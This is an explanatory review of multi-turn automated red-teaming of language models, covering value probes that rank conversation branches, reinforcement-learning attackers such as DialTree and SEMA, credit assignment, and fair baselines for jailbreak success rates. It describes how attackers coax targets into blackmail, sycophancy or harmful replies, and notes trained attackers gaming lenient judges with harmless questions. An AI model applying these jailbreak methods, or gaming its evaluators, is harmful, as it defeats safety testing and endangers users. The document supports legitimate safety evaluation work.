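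Suppose that in an earlier audit, the auditor tried to get a target to agree that 17 + 25 = 43. After an opening exchange that scored 0.1, the auditor tried both the worksheet and the question about carrying, then tried two different follow-up prompts after each. The scores are again invented.

| Conversation | Score now | Scores one turn later | Value with the average | Value with the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
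| Worksheet | 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.48 | 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.57 |
| Carrying | 0 | 1 and 0.2 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 |

The worksheet has the higher current score, but carrying has the higher value under both formulas. The same calculation one step earlier gives the opening exchange a value of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.51 = 0.559 with the average and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.91 with the maximum. The opening scored only 0.1, but its value includes credit for a success two turns later.

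These values can exceed 1, so they are not probabilities. For example, a conversation that scores 0.5 on each of its last four turns has a value of about 1.72 at the first of them. Conversations with more turns left tend to have higher values because there are more scores to add. This is not a problem in a beam search, which compares only conversations of the same length.

### From activations to a value

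The second step is to predict these values for conversations whose future is unknown. As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Jao and Lampinen take one layer and average its activations over the latest prompt and reply. The result is a single list, $h(s)$, which also reflects the earlier turns because the model has them in its input. The estimate is

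$\hat{V}(s) = w \cdot h(s)$

The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training sets the weights, $w$, to minimise the squared difference between the estimates and the backed-up values. The target model doesn't change. Jao and Lampinen train a separate probe for each behaviour and model size and use validation data to choose the layer.

Such a simple model could work if the target's activations shift in a consistent direction as it moves towards the behaviour. Jao and Lampinen cite earlier studies in which linear probes detected truthfulness and strategic deception. Those probes mostly classified a model's current state, whereas a Value Probe has to predict later scores.

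A probe can also learn irrelevant features of how researchers produced its training data. Before building Value Probes, Jao and Lampinen trained simpler probes to distinguish conversations that showed a behaviour from matched conversations that didn't, and compared four ways of creating the matches. When a separate model wrote the contrasting reply, the probe reached an AUC of 0.94 on similar test data. AUC is the probability of ranking a positive example above a negative one, so 0.5 is chance. On test data from the other three methods, the probe's average AUC was 0.51. It had apparently learned to recognise the other model's writing style. Training on a balanced mixture of all four methods produced the best transfer, with an average AUC of 0.72.

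For the same reason, they check that neither the judge nor the probe can rely on labels left in the transcript, such as the name of the behaviour. In one check, they remove all the target's replies and confirm that the judge's score drops to its minimum.

### Separating the search from the ranking

The main experiment tested three versions of Gemma 3, Google's open-weight model, with about 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. It covered 18 behaviours, including sycophancy, blackmail and disregard for animal welfare, with ten audits for each combination of method, model size and behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the prompts for every method. The beam searches kept four conversations, tried two prompts from each, and lasted 12 turns.

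Jao and Lampinen cut off each Petri audit once it had used as many tokens as the matching beam search. They counted the auditor's and target's tokens separately and used the later of the two cut-off points, which slightly favours Petri. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored every turn of every audit, and the highest score became the result. The table gives the average of these peak scores over the 18 behaviours.

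| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random selection | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, average-value probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, maximum-value probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, Claude Opus 4.8 forecast | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The judge gives partial credit for movement towards the behaviour, so an average score of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of audits succeeded. It could come from many fairly strong examples or from a mix of complete successes and weak results.

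The random method helps separate the gain from the search structure from the gain from ranking with a probe. It has the same structure as the other beam searches but chooses the four survivors by chance. Comparing the methods behaviour by behaviour, Jao and Lampinen found that random selection beat Petri by 0.24 on the 4B model and by 0.15 on each of the larger ones, with 95% confidence intervals that extend about 0.1 either side and exclude zero. Ranking with a probe added another 0.06 to 0.10, and those intervals also exclude zero. The search structure accounts for about 60% to 80% of the total improvement over Petri.

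Jao and Lampinen attribute the first gain to breadth and the repeated scoring of competing branches. But random selection beat Petri without scoring anything during the search, so repeated scoring can't explain that result. Breadth is a plausible reason, since four conversations are less likely to all get stuck than one is. The auditor's task is also easier in the beam search, where it only proposes prompts and doesn't decide when to roll back.

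Some of the gain may come from how the researchers measured success. Two methods that use the same number of tokens may produce different numbers of scored replies, because each reply in a long conversation uses more input tokens than one in a short conversation. The method that produces more replies has more chances to get a high peak score, including a mistaken one. Judges are also inconsistent. In Anthropic's preliminary experiments, when a judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation between 0.75 and 0.85.

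Random selection also chose only among candidates that a capable model had proposed, not among all possible conversations, so the result shows that breadth helps when the proposals are already good. With a weak auditor, the balance between the two gains could be quite different.

A high peak score isn't always desirable in an audit. Anthropic found that early versions of Petri's auditor sometimes pressured the target into behaviour that is only interesting when it arises naturally. The peak score measures only the target's replies, not how realistic the conversation was, which Petri's judge rates separately.

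### Comparing the probe with a model judge

The probes did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model that forecast from the text. The average difference between a probe and the forecast was 0.05 or less in all six comparisons, and the confidence interval included zero in four of them. In the other two, the forecast did better on the 4B model and the average-value probe did better on the 27B model. The forecast's gain over random selection on the 27B model was only 0.04 ± 0.07, so it may not have helped there.

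The forecasting model added 288 calls per audit, which the token matching excluded. A probe uses activations that the target computes anyway while writing its reply, so it adds almost no compute during the audit. It does need earlier audits with scores for every turn, which the matching also excluded. A probe might therefore save little for someone who audits one model once for one behaviour, but it could save a great deal for someone who audits many models for the same behaviours.

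The probes only tied with the large language model, although *AERIC*'s claim about hidden states might suggest that they would win clearly. A simple linear probe and a large language model differ in so many ways that the tie can't show whether the activations contained more information than the text. It does show that the probe extracted enough information to make similar choices with much less computation.

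None of the five methods ranked candidates by the ordinary judge's current score, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain of 0.06 to 0.10 came from predicting later behaviour and how much from recognising behaviour that had already begun. The probes were good at recognition, ranking a turn the judge had flagged above one it hadn't more than 80% of the time. A beam search that used the current score would test whether looking ahead adds anything.

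### Training probes on a smaller model

Audits of a well-behaved target yield few high scores to train on. Jao and Lampinen addressed this by reusing audits of Gemma 3 4B. They fed the old transcripts, including the small model's replies, to a larger model and recorded its activations. They kept the original scores and trained a probe to predict the values from the new activations. The training used none of the larger model's own replies.

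On Gemma 3 12B and 27B, these probes did as well as probes trained on the model's own audits, with average differences of about 0.01 or less. On Gemma 4 31B, a newer model, both kinds of transferred probe averaged 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random selection. A different judge scored the Gemma 4 audits, so these scores can't be compared with the Gemma 3 results. No probe was trained on Gemma 4's own audits, so it is unknown whether one would have done better.

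The transfer is surprising because the training values reflect how often the 4B model gave in, and the larger models presumably reply differently. But a beam search uses only the order of the candidates, so if the same kinds of conversation are promising for both models, the search can still choose well even when the probe overestimates every value on the larger one. The probes may also have learned features of the conversation that matter for any Gemma model, rather than ones specific to the target. Jao and Lampinen haven't tested whether their probes transfer to a different family of models.

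### Best follow-up or average follow-up

A maximum-value probe learns the value of the best follow-up, while an average-value probe learns the value of an average one. In principle, the first should be more useful to a tester who can choose among follow-ups. The maximum-value probe beat the average-value probe by 0.04 on the 4B model. It was 0.01 ahead on the 12B model and 0.01 behind on the 27B model, but neither of these differences is distinguishable from zero.

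Jao and Lampinen offer three possible explanations. First, with only two candidates per conversation, the highest value and the average are usually close. Second, a linear probe on averaged activations may be too simple to represent the difference, even if the target's activations contain it. Finally, both formulas add up noisy judge scores from several later turns, and the noise may be larger than the difference.

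Arithmetic gives some support to the first explanation. If values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the better of two would average 0.67 and the best of eight 0.89, while the mean would stay at 0.50. A test with more candidates would therefore give the maximum more chance to stand out from the mean. Jao and Lampinen also suggest measuring how many turns the behaviour takes to appear, since the peak score doesn't reflect speed.

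Taking the maximum can also overestimate the value of the best follow-up. The second Bellman equation averages over replies before it picks the best prompt, but each continuation in the training data has only one reply, so the maximum favors lucky replies as well as good prompts. If two prompts each succeed 20% of the time, the best follow-up is worth 0.20. But at least one of the two will succeed in 36% of cases, so the formula gives an average of 0.36. Sampling several replies to each prompt and averaging them first would remove most of this bias.

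### Access and timing

A Value Probe needs the target's activations, so it can be used only on open-weight models or by a company testing its own. Testers who can only send prompts could perhaps run the transcript through an open-weight model and train a probe on that model's activations. Belaire and colleagues did something similar for defence, with a critic that used the hidden states of Zephyr-7b-beta, a small open-weight model, to choose among outputs from GPT-5.4-mini. On a set of clinical conversations, this raised the share of adversarial requests that the system resisted from 45.9% to 75.5%. But the critic scored the defending model's options, so the result doesn't show that a similar probe could rank a tester's branches.

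The probe also needs activations from both the prompt and the reply, so the search has to send all eight candidates to the target before it can rank them. The probe therefore replaces calls to a judge but doesn't reduce the 96 calls to the target. A tester who wanted to discard weak prompts before sending them would still have to predict the replies, for instance with a stand-in model.

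## Training a model to plan the conversation

The searches in the previous sections start over for each test goal. If a tester needs 100 calls to find an opening that works for one goal, the next goal takes about another 100, even if a similar opening would work for both. Reinforcement learning can avoid some of this repetition. A tester model holds many practice conversations, a judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write the prompts that came before high scores. The trained model can then write a promising first prompt without searching a tree.

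A tester can still search, either during training or during the test. Search during training uses calls to a practice target, and the results update the tester model's weights, so it can help with goals the tester has never seen. Search during the test uses calls to the real target and helps only with the current goal. A paper that counts only the calls made during the test understates how many a trained tester used in total. The systems in this section keep the practice target fixed, and a later section covers training the tester and target together.

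### An early example

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dialogue Action Tokens*, treated dialogue as something like chess, but with consequences harder to predict. They left the attacking model, Llama 3 8B, unchanged and trained a small network to steer it. Before each prompt, the network takes the model's activations for the conversation so far and outputs 64 numbers. A second component turns these into two artificial tokens, which go in front of the transcript and influence what the model writes. Earlier attempts to train dialogue models directly on a reward had often produced text that no longer resembled human language, and leaving the model unchanged limits this problem.

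The training data came from 120,000 conversations of three turns each. A critic learned to estimate the score each choice would lead to later, as in the previous section, and the network learned to make choices with high estimates. Only the network is used at test time, and it doesn't predict replies or compare branches, so all the lookahead happens in training.

Success rose from 5.0% to 28.9% on the practice target, another copy of Llama 3 8B, and from 3.1% to 18.9% on Llama 2 7B. But Li and colleagues used the same 159 goals for practice and testing, so these figures are weak evidence of success on new goals. The practice conversations also took 360,000 target replies, enough for 3,600 searches of 100 calls each. Training on this scale makes sense only for someone who has many goals to test or a practice target that is much cheaper to run than the real one.

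### Branching conversations in DialTree

DialTree, the system by Guo and colleagues, searches a tree of conversations during training. The attacking model is Llama 3.1 8B, and it trains against a much smaller target, Llama 3.2 1B. It first learns from 397 example conversations and then practises on 500 goals. In the main experiment, the attacking model writes four candidate prompts at each point in a conversation, and the target answers all of them. Each remaining conversation then branches again, up to five turns.

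After every turn, the system prunes branches where the attacking model failed to produce both its reasoning and a prompt, and branches that have gone off topic. If too many remain, it keeps a random selection. A branch ends early if a classifier rates the target's reply as harmful. Each conversation that survives pruning receives a final reward of 1 if any turn passed the threshold and 0 otherwise. The system never estimates which branches are more promising, so its search is closer to beam search with random selection than to Monte Carlo tree search.

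Guo and colleagues tested the attacking model without the tree, giving it one conversation of up to five turns per goal. On 200 new goals and 12 target models released in 2025 or earlier, DialTree succeeded 81.5% of the time on average. X-Teaming came second with 37.3%. DialTree succeeded 71.0% of the time on Claude 4 Sonnet, where no other method exceeded 26.0%. Its lowest success rate was 53.5%, on gpt-oss-20b. X-Teaming reached 48.0% on GPT-4o in this test, compared with 94.3% in its own paper, where it could try ten plans per goal.

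The ablations used 200 training goals and two candidate prompts at each point instead of four.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 71.5% | 86.5% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| No format check | 62.5% | 75.5% | 58.5% | 65.5% |
| No topic check | 61.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% | 69.3% |
| Neither check | 47.0% | 69.5% | 37.0% | 51.2% |

A version with both checks but no tree, trained on separate conversations, averaged about 66%. That is 9.8 points below the full system but well above X-Teaming's 48% on the same three targets. A tree without either check would barely have beaten X-Teaming. The tree therefore helps, but training on well-formed conversations that stay on the subject accounts for more of DialTree's lead.

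The tree can also reduce the number of calls to the target. With two prompts at each point and no pruning, a five-turn tree contains 32 conversations and needs 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 replies from the target. Thirty-two separate five-turn conversations would need 160.

Success rose as the tree grew from one turn to five and fell slightly at seven. Guo and colleagues suggest a single final reward gives too little guidance over longer conversations. Tree depth in this ablation was also the number of turns in the conversation, so the rise may come from more chances to succeed as well as from better planning.

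### Which prompt deserves the credit

DialTree and the three systems below all build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several conversations about the same goal. If $R_i$ is the score of conversation $i$, its advantage is

$\hat{A}_i = \dfrac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes every prompt in a conversation more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

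Suppose four conversations in the arithmetic example score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The first and third conversations open with the question about carrying, and the other two open with the worksheet. The third fails only because the tester chose the wrong follow-up, but training penalises its opening as much as its follow-up. Because of this credit assignment problem, the question about carrying receives +1 and −1, for no net change, although it is the better opening.

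These errors mostly cancel out over many groups, because a better opening appears in more of the successes, but this can take a long time. For the tester who chose prompts by tossing a coin, the question about carrying led to success 18.75% of the time and the worksheet 14.25%. Separating these rates by two standard errors takes about 540 conversations with each opening. A tree speeds this up for early prompts, since many conversations share the same opening and training uses all their scores to adjust it. That may explain part of the tree's 9.8 points.

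The model also learns nothing from a group in which every conversation fails. If each conversation had a 1% chance of success, 72% of groups of 32 would contain no successes. This is a reason to practise on an easy target or to give partial credit.

Early in DialTree's training, about 60% of conversations had negative advantages, and the resulting penalties also applied to the markers that separate the attacking model's reasoning from its prompt. The model had learned to write these markers correctly, but the penalties undid this. Within 40 training steps, nearly all its conversations contained a malformed turn and the reward had collapsed. Exempting the markers from penalties kept the share of malformed conversations below 50% for most of the training.

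### Two remedies from 2026

Park and colleagues give each turn its own advantage. They add up the judge's scores from turn $t$ to the end of the conversation and compare this total with the totals of the other conversations from the same turn:

$G_{i,t} = \sum_{k=t}^{T} R_{i,k} \qquad \hat{A}_{i,t} = \dfrac{G_{i,t} - \text{mean}(G_t)}{\text{std}(G_t)}$

Here $R_{i,k}$ is the score of conversation $i$ at turn $k$. A prompt no longer receives credit for scores that came before it. Suppose one conversation scores 0.6 and then 0, while another scores 0 and then 0.5. Counting the whole conversation gives the first conversation's second prompt 0.6 and the other's 0.5, even though the first conversation scored 0 at that turn. Counting only from turn two gives them 0 and 0.5, which ranks them correctly.

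This remedy works only if the judge scores every turn. If the judge scores only the final reply, every total $G_{i,t}$ equals that score, and the four conversations above get +1, +1, −1 and −1 at every turn, just as before. The good opening in the failed conversation can avoid the penalty only if the judge gave the target's first reply some credit.

*Not All Turns Matter* instead starts from the final score and divides it among the turns. After a successful conversation, its system removes one earlier turn from the transcript, sends the last prompt again and measures how far the score falls. It repeats this for each earlier turn and gives more credit to those whose removal lowered the score. By this test, 47.1% of the earlier turns in successful conversations were necessary and the rest were redundant.

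Chance could inflate the measured share of necessary turns. If the target would have refused the last prompt 30% of the time with the transcript intact, about 30% of turns would look necessary even if none were. Resending the last prompt with nothing removed would show the size of this effect. The test can also miss useful turns. If either of two turns would have been enough, removing one at a time makes both look redundant.

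Removal is less informative after a failure, because it left the outcome unchanged 94.1% of the time. The system therefore penalizes a prompt more if it is unusual for that stage of a successful conversation with the same target, or if it has drifted from the goal. The good opening in the third conversation could receive a penalty close to zero instead of −1, but never a reward. The system adds a separate penalty whenever the target refuses.

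Both papers compared their methods with one that gives every turn the same credit. The table uses the better of Park and colleagues' two versions in each row.

| Experiment | Same credit for every turn | Turn-level credit |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, practice target, one attempt | 84.1% | 87.8% |
| Park and colleagues, three other targets, one attempt | 84.2% | 88.7% |
| Park and colleagues, practice target, three attempts | 97.2% | 98.6% |
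| Park and colleagues, three other targets, three attempts | 95.5% | 96.7% |
| *Not All Turns Matter*, practice targets, one attempt | 72.4% | 85.0% |

In Park and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the gain with one attempt on targets other than the practice target came from Gemma 2 9B, where success rose from about 68% to 82%. The difference on the other two models was at most 1.5 points. Their clearest evidence that looking ahead helps comes from the practice target with three attempts. Training succeeded 90.6% of the time when each prompt was credited only with the score of the next reply, compared with 97.3% when immediate and later scores had equal weight.

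In *Not All Turns Matter*, ordinary GRPO raised the success rate from 29.0% to 72.4%. Dividing the credit for successes raised it to 77.5%, and dividing the penalties for failures raised it to 81.6%. The penalty for refusals added the rest of the 12.6-point gain over ordinary GRPO, but that penalty is extra feedback, so dividing the credit accounts for about nine of those points.

The two remedies also differ in how much computation they add. Park and colleagues' calculation took about 0.003 seconds of a 149-second training step. The removal test needs four more replies from the target for each five-turn success.

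### Does a trained tester need to read the replies?

A model can learn to write useful early prompts without reading the target's replies. *SEMA* trains a model to write all of a conversation's prompts at once, for two main reasons. The model searches only over sequences of prompts instead of every combination of prompts and replies. It also can't drift from the original goal by following the target's harmless deflections.

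On GPT-4.1-mini, *SEMA*'s fixed plans succeeded on 79.8% of HarmBench goals with one attempt, compared with 47.8% for Crescendo, the best adaptive method tested. A hand-written method that, like *SEMA*, ignores the target's replies reached 62.3%. *SEMA* reports similar leads on two smaller models. But the adaptive methods had written their prompts while talking to GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4o, so those results don't show how well these methods adapt to the smaller models.

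Crescendo's attacking model had no special training, so the gap on GPT-4.1-mini doesn't show whether replies matter. Park and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because they trained both kinds of attacker against Llama 3.1 8B. In their main result, their own system scored 98.3% and their reproduction of *SEMA* scored 86.6%, but their system used a newer attacking model. The difference is smaller when both use Qwen2.5 3B.

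| Attacker | Reads replies | Practice target | Three other targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SEMA*, reproduced | No | 93.4% | 84.3% |
| Park and colleagues, totals as in the formula above | Yes | 90.1% | 88.8% |
| Park and colleagues, immediate and later scores weighted equally | Yes | 93.9% | 92.6% |

Reading the replies made little difference on the practice target, Llama, but the adaptive attackers did 4 to 8 points better than those with a fixed plan on the other targets. This is probably because practising against Llama teaches the model which sequences suit Llama's usual answers, and a fixed plan can't be changed when another target answers differently.

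These figures count an attack as successful if it works on any turn in any of three attempts. This puts *SEMA* at a disadvantage because its training rewards only the last reply. But the pattern is the same when there is one attempt and only the last turn counts. Under that scoring, Park and colleagues' newer attacking model led by 0.3 points on the practice target and by 13.3 on four others.

An attacker that can adapt may still depend little on the target's replies. When Park and colleagues' system succeeded on Qwen2.5 7B, the first success came at turn 1.26 on average, so at least 74% of these first successes came on the first prompt, before there was a reply to read. Their reward encourages this because it adds up the scores of all five turns, so an early success can earn credit several times. DialTree rewards success only once, but 26.1% of its conversations still succeeded on the first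 turn.

Researchers could measure how much reading the target's replies helps by training the same model twice with the same reward and hiding the replies from one copy. The existing results suggest that a tester doesn't need an explicit model of the replies when the target resembles the one it practised on. They don't show this for behaviours where the target's answer determines what the tester must say next, such as when the target asks whether the textbook really has 18 + 25.

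Longer fixed plans also have limits. *SEMA* got its best results with a limit of seven turns in training, and did worse with a limit of ten. The paper suggests that its small attacking model, with 3 billion parameters, may not have been able to write good ten-turn plans reliably.

### How training can go wrong

A tester model learns whatever the judge rewards. If the judge in the arithmetic example gave a point for any reply containing 43, the tester could earn it by prompting the target to add 18 and 25. An ablation of *SEMA* rewarded the attacking model whenever the target didn't refuse, and the model learned to send harmless questions. The target never refused them, but a stricter judge counted no successes. Removing only the part of the reward that compares the answer with the original goal lowered success from 67.5% to 50.4%.

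Using a different judge for the final test makes this easier to detect. Guo and colleagues trained with one classifier and tested with GPT-4o, counting only its top score as a success. *Not All Turns Matter* used the same classifier for training and its main results, though its attacker also outperformed the other methods under two other judges.

Park and colleagues compared three judges on the same attacker. On the four easier targets, the success rate was close to 100% under all three. On gpt-oss-20b, averaged over three benchmarks, the attacker succeeded on about 28% of goals under the judge used in training, and on about 14% and 13% under the other two. Either the attacker had learned to exploit the training judge or that judge is more lenient. Scoring an attacker trained with a different judge would help distinguish these explanations.

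A tester model can also learn one strategy that works and use it for every goal. The attack success rate doesn't show this, because one strategy that succeeds on 200 goals scores the same as 200 different strategies that each succeed on one. Guo and colleagues measured variety with Self-BLEU, which rises as texts share more wording. Self-BLEU fell from 0.554 with one candidate prompt per turn to 0.160 with four, then rose to 0.269 with eight as similar conversations accumulated. Because the metric compares only wording, the same idea phrased in two different ways would still count as varied.

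Park and colleagues tried rewarding successful prompts that differed from the other prompts in the same group. This lowered the overall success rate by about one or two points. An evaluator who wants to find several weaknesses may reasonably accept that loss.

Finally, an attacker may overfit to the model it trains against. In *Not All Turns Matter*, an attacker trained against gpt-oss-20b succeeded only 56.0% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. An attacker trained against both models together succeeded 84.5% of the time on Llama and also did well on models it hadn't trained against. In Park and colleagues' experiments, one version of the attacker succeeded 97.8% of the time on Llama with three attempts but averaged only 14% on gpt-oss-20b. The version that ignored later scores did worse on Llama but reached 29% on gpt-oss-20b.

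DialTree transferred much better, although it was trained against only one model, which had 1 billion parameters, so training against a single target doesn't always lead to overfitting. But when a trained tester rarely succeeds on a new model, the cause may be the tester's training rather than the new model's resistance. Training another copy of the tester against the new model can help distinguish the two. When Park and colleagues trained against gpt-oss-20b itself, the success rate on that model rose to over 90%.

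## Testing whether planning ahead found more

A method that plans ahead usually sends many more prompts than a single-prompt test, so it can find more failures even if the planning doesn't help. To show that planning helped, a tester has to compare the method with simpler ones that send the same number of prompts.

### What retries achieve on their own

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

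$1 - (1-p)^n$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. A search that sends 20 prompts per goal and succeeds on 60% of goals has therefore done slightly worse than simply repeating such an attempt 20 times.

The formula holds only if every goal is equally hard. If half the goals have a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other half have no chance, the average is still 5%, but only 44% of goals succeed within 20 attempts. A tester therefore has to run the repeated attempts rather than calculate their result from a single-attempt average.

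Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran such a baseline in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. An earlier evaluation had given each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request but sent the unmodified request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request 50 times to Llama 2 7B, with a setting that made its replies highly random, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on the same model, and most had scored below 60%. The judges used in the two evaluations were not identical, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Some of the requests were also harmless, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps, which makes repetition look more effective than it would on a better set.

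The same problem affects claims about multi-turn conversations. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success with five turns and 35% with one, and attributes the difference to adaptation and gradual build-up. But if every goal were equally hard, at least one of five independent single-turn attempts would succeed 88% of the time, so these two figures alone can't show that the conversation helped.

*SEMA-Auto* scores only the last turn of each conversation, so that longer conversations don't get extra chances to succeed. It argues that a multi-turn tester who counts success on any of $N$ turns should have to beat a single-prompt tester with $N$ attempts. Under last-turn scoring, a conversation counts as one attempt, just as a single prompt does, though it still takes more calls. This scoring also leaves out successes that the target later retracts.

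### A fair experiment

Suppose a tester wants to know whether looking ahead makes it easier to get a target to agree to false sums. The tester sets aside 200 false sums that were not used to develop the methods. Every method uses the same tester model, judge, and target version and settings. For each sum, a method can make up to 60 calls to the target, enough for 60 single prompts or 12 five-turn conversations. A method stops work on a sum when it succeeds or runs out of calls.

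| Method | Compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompts, each written after reading earlier replies | Single prompts written without feedback | Learning from failed attempts |
| Fixed plan | Single prompts written without feedback | Having earlier turns in the target's input |
| Turn-by-turn reaction | Fixed plan | Reading each reply before writing the next prompt |
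| Lookahead of one turn | Turn-by-turn reaction | Comparing several candidates and their likely replies |
| Lookahead of two turns, then three | Lookahead one turn shorter | Depth |

The comparison between a fixed plan and single prompts is the hardest to control, because the prompts differ as well as the number of turns. Sending the last prompt of each plan on its own in a new conversation would help, since any difference in its success would then come from the earlier turns.

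A test of lookahead also needs a control that tries the same number of branches but chooses among them at random. Jao and Lampinen included this control in their token-matched comparison with Petri, and it kept most of the gain without ranking the branches.

When the tester looks ahead by sampling the target and rolling back, those samples count toward the 60 calls, so deeper lookahead leaves room for fewer conversations. The two-turn lookahead described earlier, with 20 samples of every candidate prompt, needed 780 calls. A single prompt with only a 1% chance of success would almost certainly succeed at least once in 780 independent attempts.

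Repeating one broad strategy can also work about as well as varying the plan. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of writing prompts, using the same rules for retrying and revising them. One used a single broad strategy and relied on random variation between runs, while the other used a different prepared strategy in each run. The single strategy reached a high success rate within the first few runs. The prepared strategies improved more slowly and ended at about the same level.

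The experiment needs enough trials to detect a realistic difference. In the worked example, adapting raised the success rate from 22.5% to 30%. An 80% chance of detecting that gain, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 540 independent conversations with each method. Using the same sums for every method reduces that number if some sums are consistently harder than others.

### Which costs to count

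A limit on calls counts a short prompt and the fifth turn of a conversation equally, even though the target has to process the earlier turns again at every step. If each single prompt has a 5% chance of success, four five-turn conversations have the same chance of at least one success as 20 single prompts when each conversation succeeds 23% of the time. If each prompt and its reply take 300 tokens together, a five-turn conversation processes 4,500 tokens, compared with 1,500 for five single prompts. With equal tokens, the single-prompt tester gets 60 attempts, and each conversation has to succeed 54% of the time to match that tester's chance of success. If the system stores earlier turns for reuse, the required success rate would fall between 23% and 54%.

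The tester's own computation is also part of the effort of an attack. *SIR* (2026) compares two adaptive methods for attacking agents that operate a computer, with a limit of ten runs of the target per task. SIR needed about half as many runs as the other method, MUZZLE, on average to reach its first success. Counting only runs understates SIR's advantage in total effort, because MUZZLE also goes through a series of internal model calls before each run, while SIR uses a single cycle of writing and testing. However, the average covers only the tasks that a method eventually broke, so a method that succeeds only on easy tasks can look fast.

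An attempt isn't a fixed amount of work either. *TRACE* (2026) explains how it counts attempts for several published methods. X-Teaming and Crescendo both make three attempts per goal, even when the first succeeds, but an attempt can last seven turns in X-Teaming and ten in Crescendo. ICON makes up to six attempts in sequence and stops as soon as one works. For methods that backtrack, *TRACE* doesn't use the number of turns as a measure of effort.

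Methods that plan ahead are easier to compare when researchers count every call to the target, including calls on abandoned branches. A full account also includes judge calls, training, the trials used to tune the method and any human work. *M2S* describes expert labour as the main drawback of multi-turn testing by people, and a limit on model calls doesn't account for that labour.

### What the conversation itself adds

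Multi-turn testing lets the tester learn from the target's replies, and it also puts the earlier turns in the target's input. These two changes can have opposite effects, and most comparisons make both at once.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, separated the effect of remembering earlier attempts from the effect of having many attempts. Their tester gets up to 15 attempts to make an AI agent break a rule of its task, for example by revealing a password. The tester normally remembers its earlier attempts and the agent's replies, but the agent starts afresh each time. On three of the benchmark's scenarios, the tester succeeded in 13 of 36 trials with its memory and in none without it, given the same 15 attempts.

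Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found a similar benefit from feedback in *GPT-Red*. They gave a tester model the same number of target queries either as independent attempts or in sequence, with the results of earlier attempts available. The sequential tester succeeded more often, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew. In each problem, the tester had to fill one empty slot in a prepared conversation, so this experiment was also about improving a single message.

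When Jain and colleagues let the target remember the earlier attempts as well, without changing the tester's instructions, successes fell from 31 of 54 trials to 17. They fell further, to 8, with instructions written for a continuing conversation. This is probably because failed attempts make the next one look suspicious. That explanation fits Novikova and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that removing failed attempts from the target's transcript helped when the tester kept a record of them.

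*M2S* adds evidence against the advantage of multi-turn conversation. It condensed human conversations into single prompts, which raised the success rate by up to 17.5 percentage points over the originals and cut token use by more than half on average. The token figure doesn't include the work of finding those conversations.

Li and colleagues found that human testers using multi-turn conversations did far better than automated single-prompt attacks, but the two methods differed in more than the number of turns. Early turns may also make a later request harder to refuse, and some behaviours take several turns by definition.

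With an equal number of attempts, the evidence that learning from replies helps is stronger than the evidence that keeping the target in one long conversation does. The memory experiment by Jain and colleagues comes closest to testing this directly, but it covers only three scenarios, and in each, a single well-written message can succeed, so it wouldn't settle the question for behaviours that develop over several turns. None of these experiments varied how many turns ahead the tester planned.

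### Cisco's results on 15 models

The largest paired comparison comes from Cisco, which sells AI security products. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports Cisco's tests of 15 closed models, using 2,006 single prompts for each model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The last column of the table uses the retry formula to show how many independent attempts, each succeeding at the single-turn rate, would produce the multi-turn rate.

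| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Equivalent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 5.3 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | Under 1 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | Under 1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | Under 1 |

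Conley and Chang conclude that single-turn results are a poor guide to how a model holds up under repeated pressure. The change in ranking supports this conclusion, since GPT-5.4 looks much safer than Nova 2 Lite with single prompts but less safe in conversations. However, the two kinds of test didn't have equal budgets, so a few retries could account for several of the increases.

Attacks on the three Amazon Nova models succeeded much more often with single prompts than over several turns, which suggests that the two tests also differed in their prompts, goals or scoring. If both tests had begun with the same prompts and counted a success on any turn, the multi-turn rate could hardly have been lower, because every conversation would have included the single-turn test. Cisco's team had chosen the single prompts partly because they tended to succeed. Conley and Chang describe the study as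 comparative rather than causal, and they used the existing success labels without judging the replies again.

The multi-turn results are also less precise than the number of attacks suggests, because the roughly 466 attacks on each model came from only about 97 conversations. GPT-5.4's rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points if the attacks are treated as independent. The margin would be closer to 9 points if attacks within the same conversation always had the same outcome.

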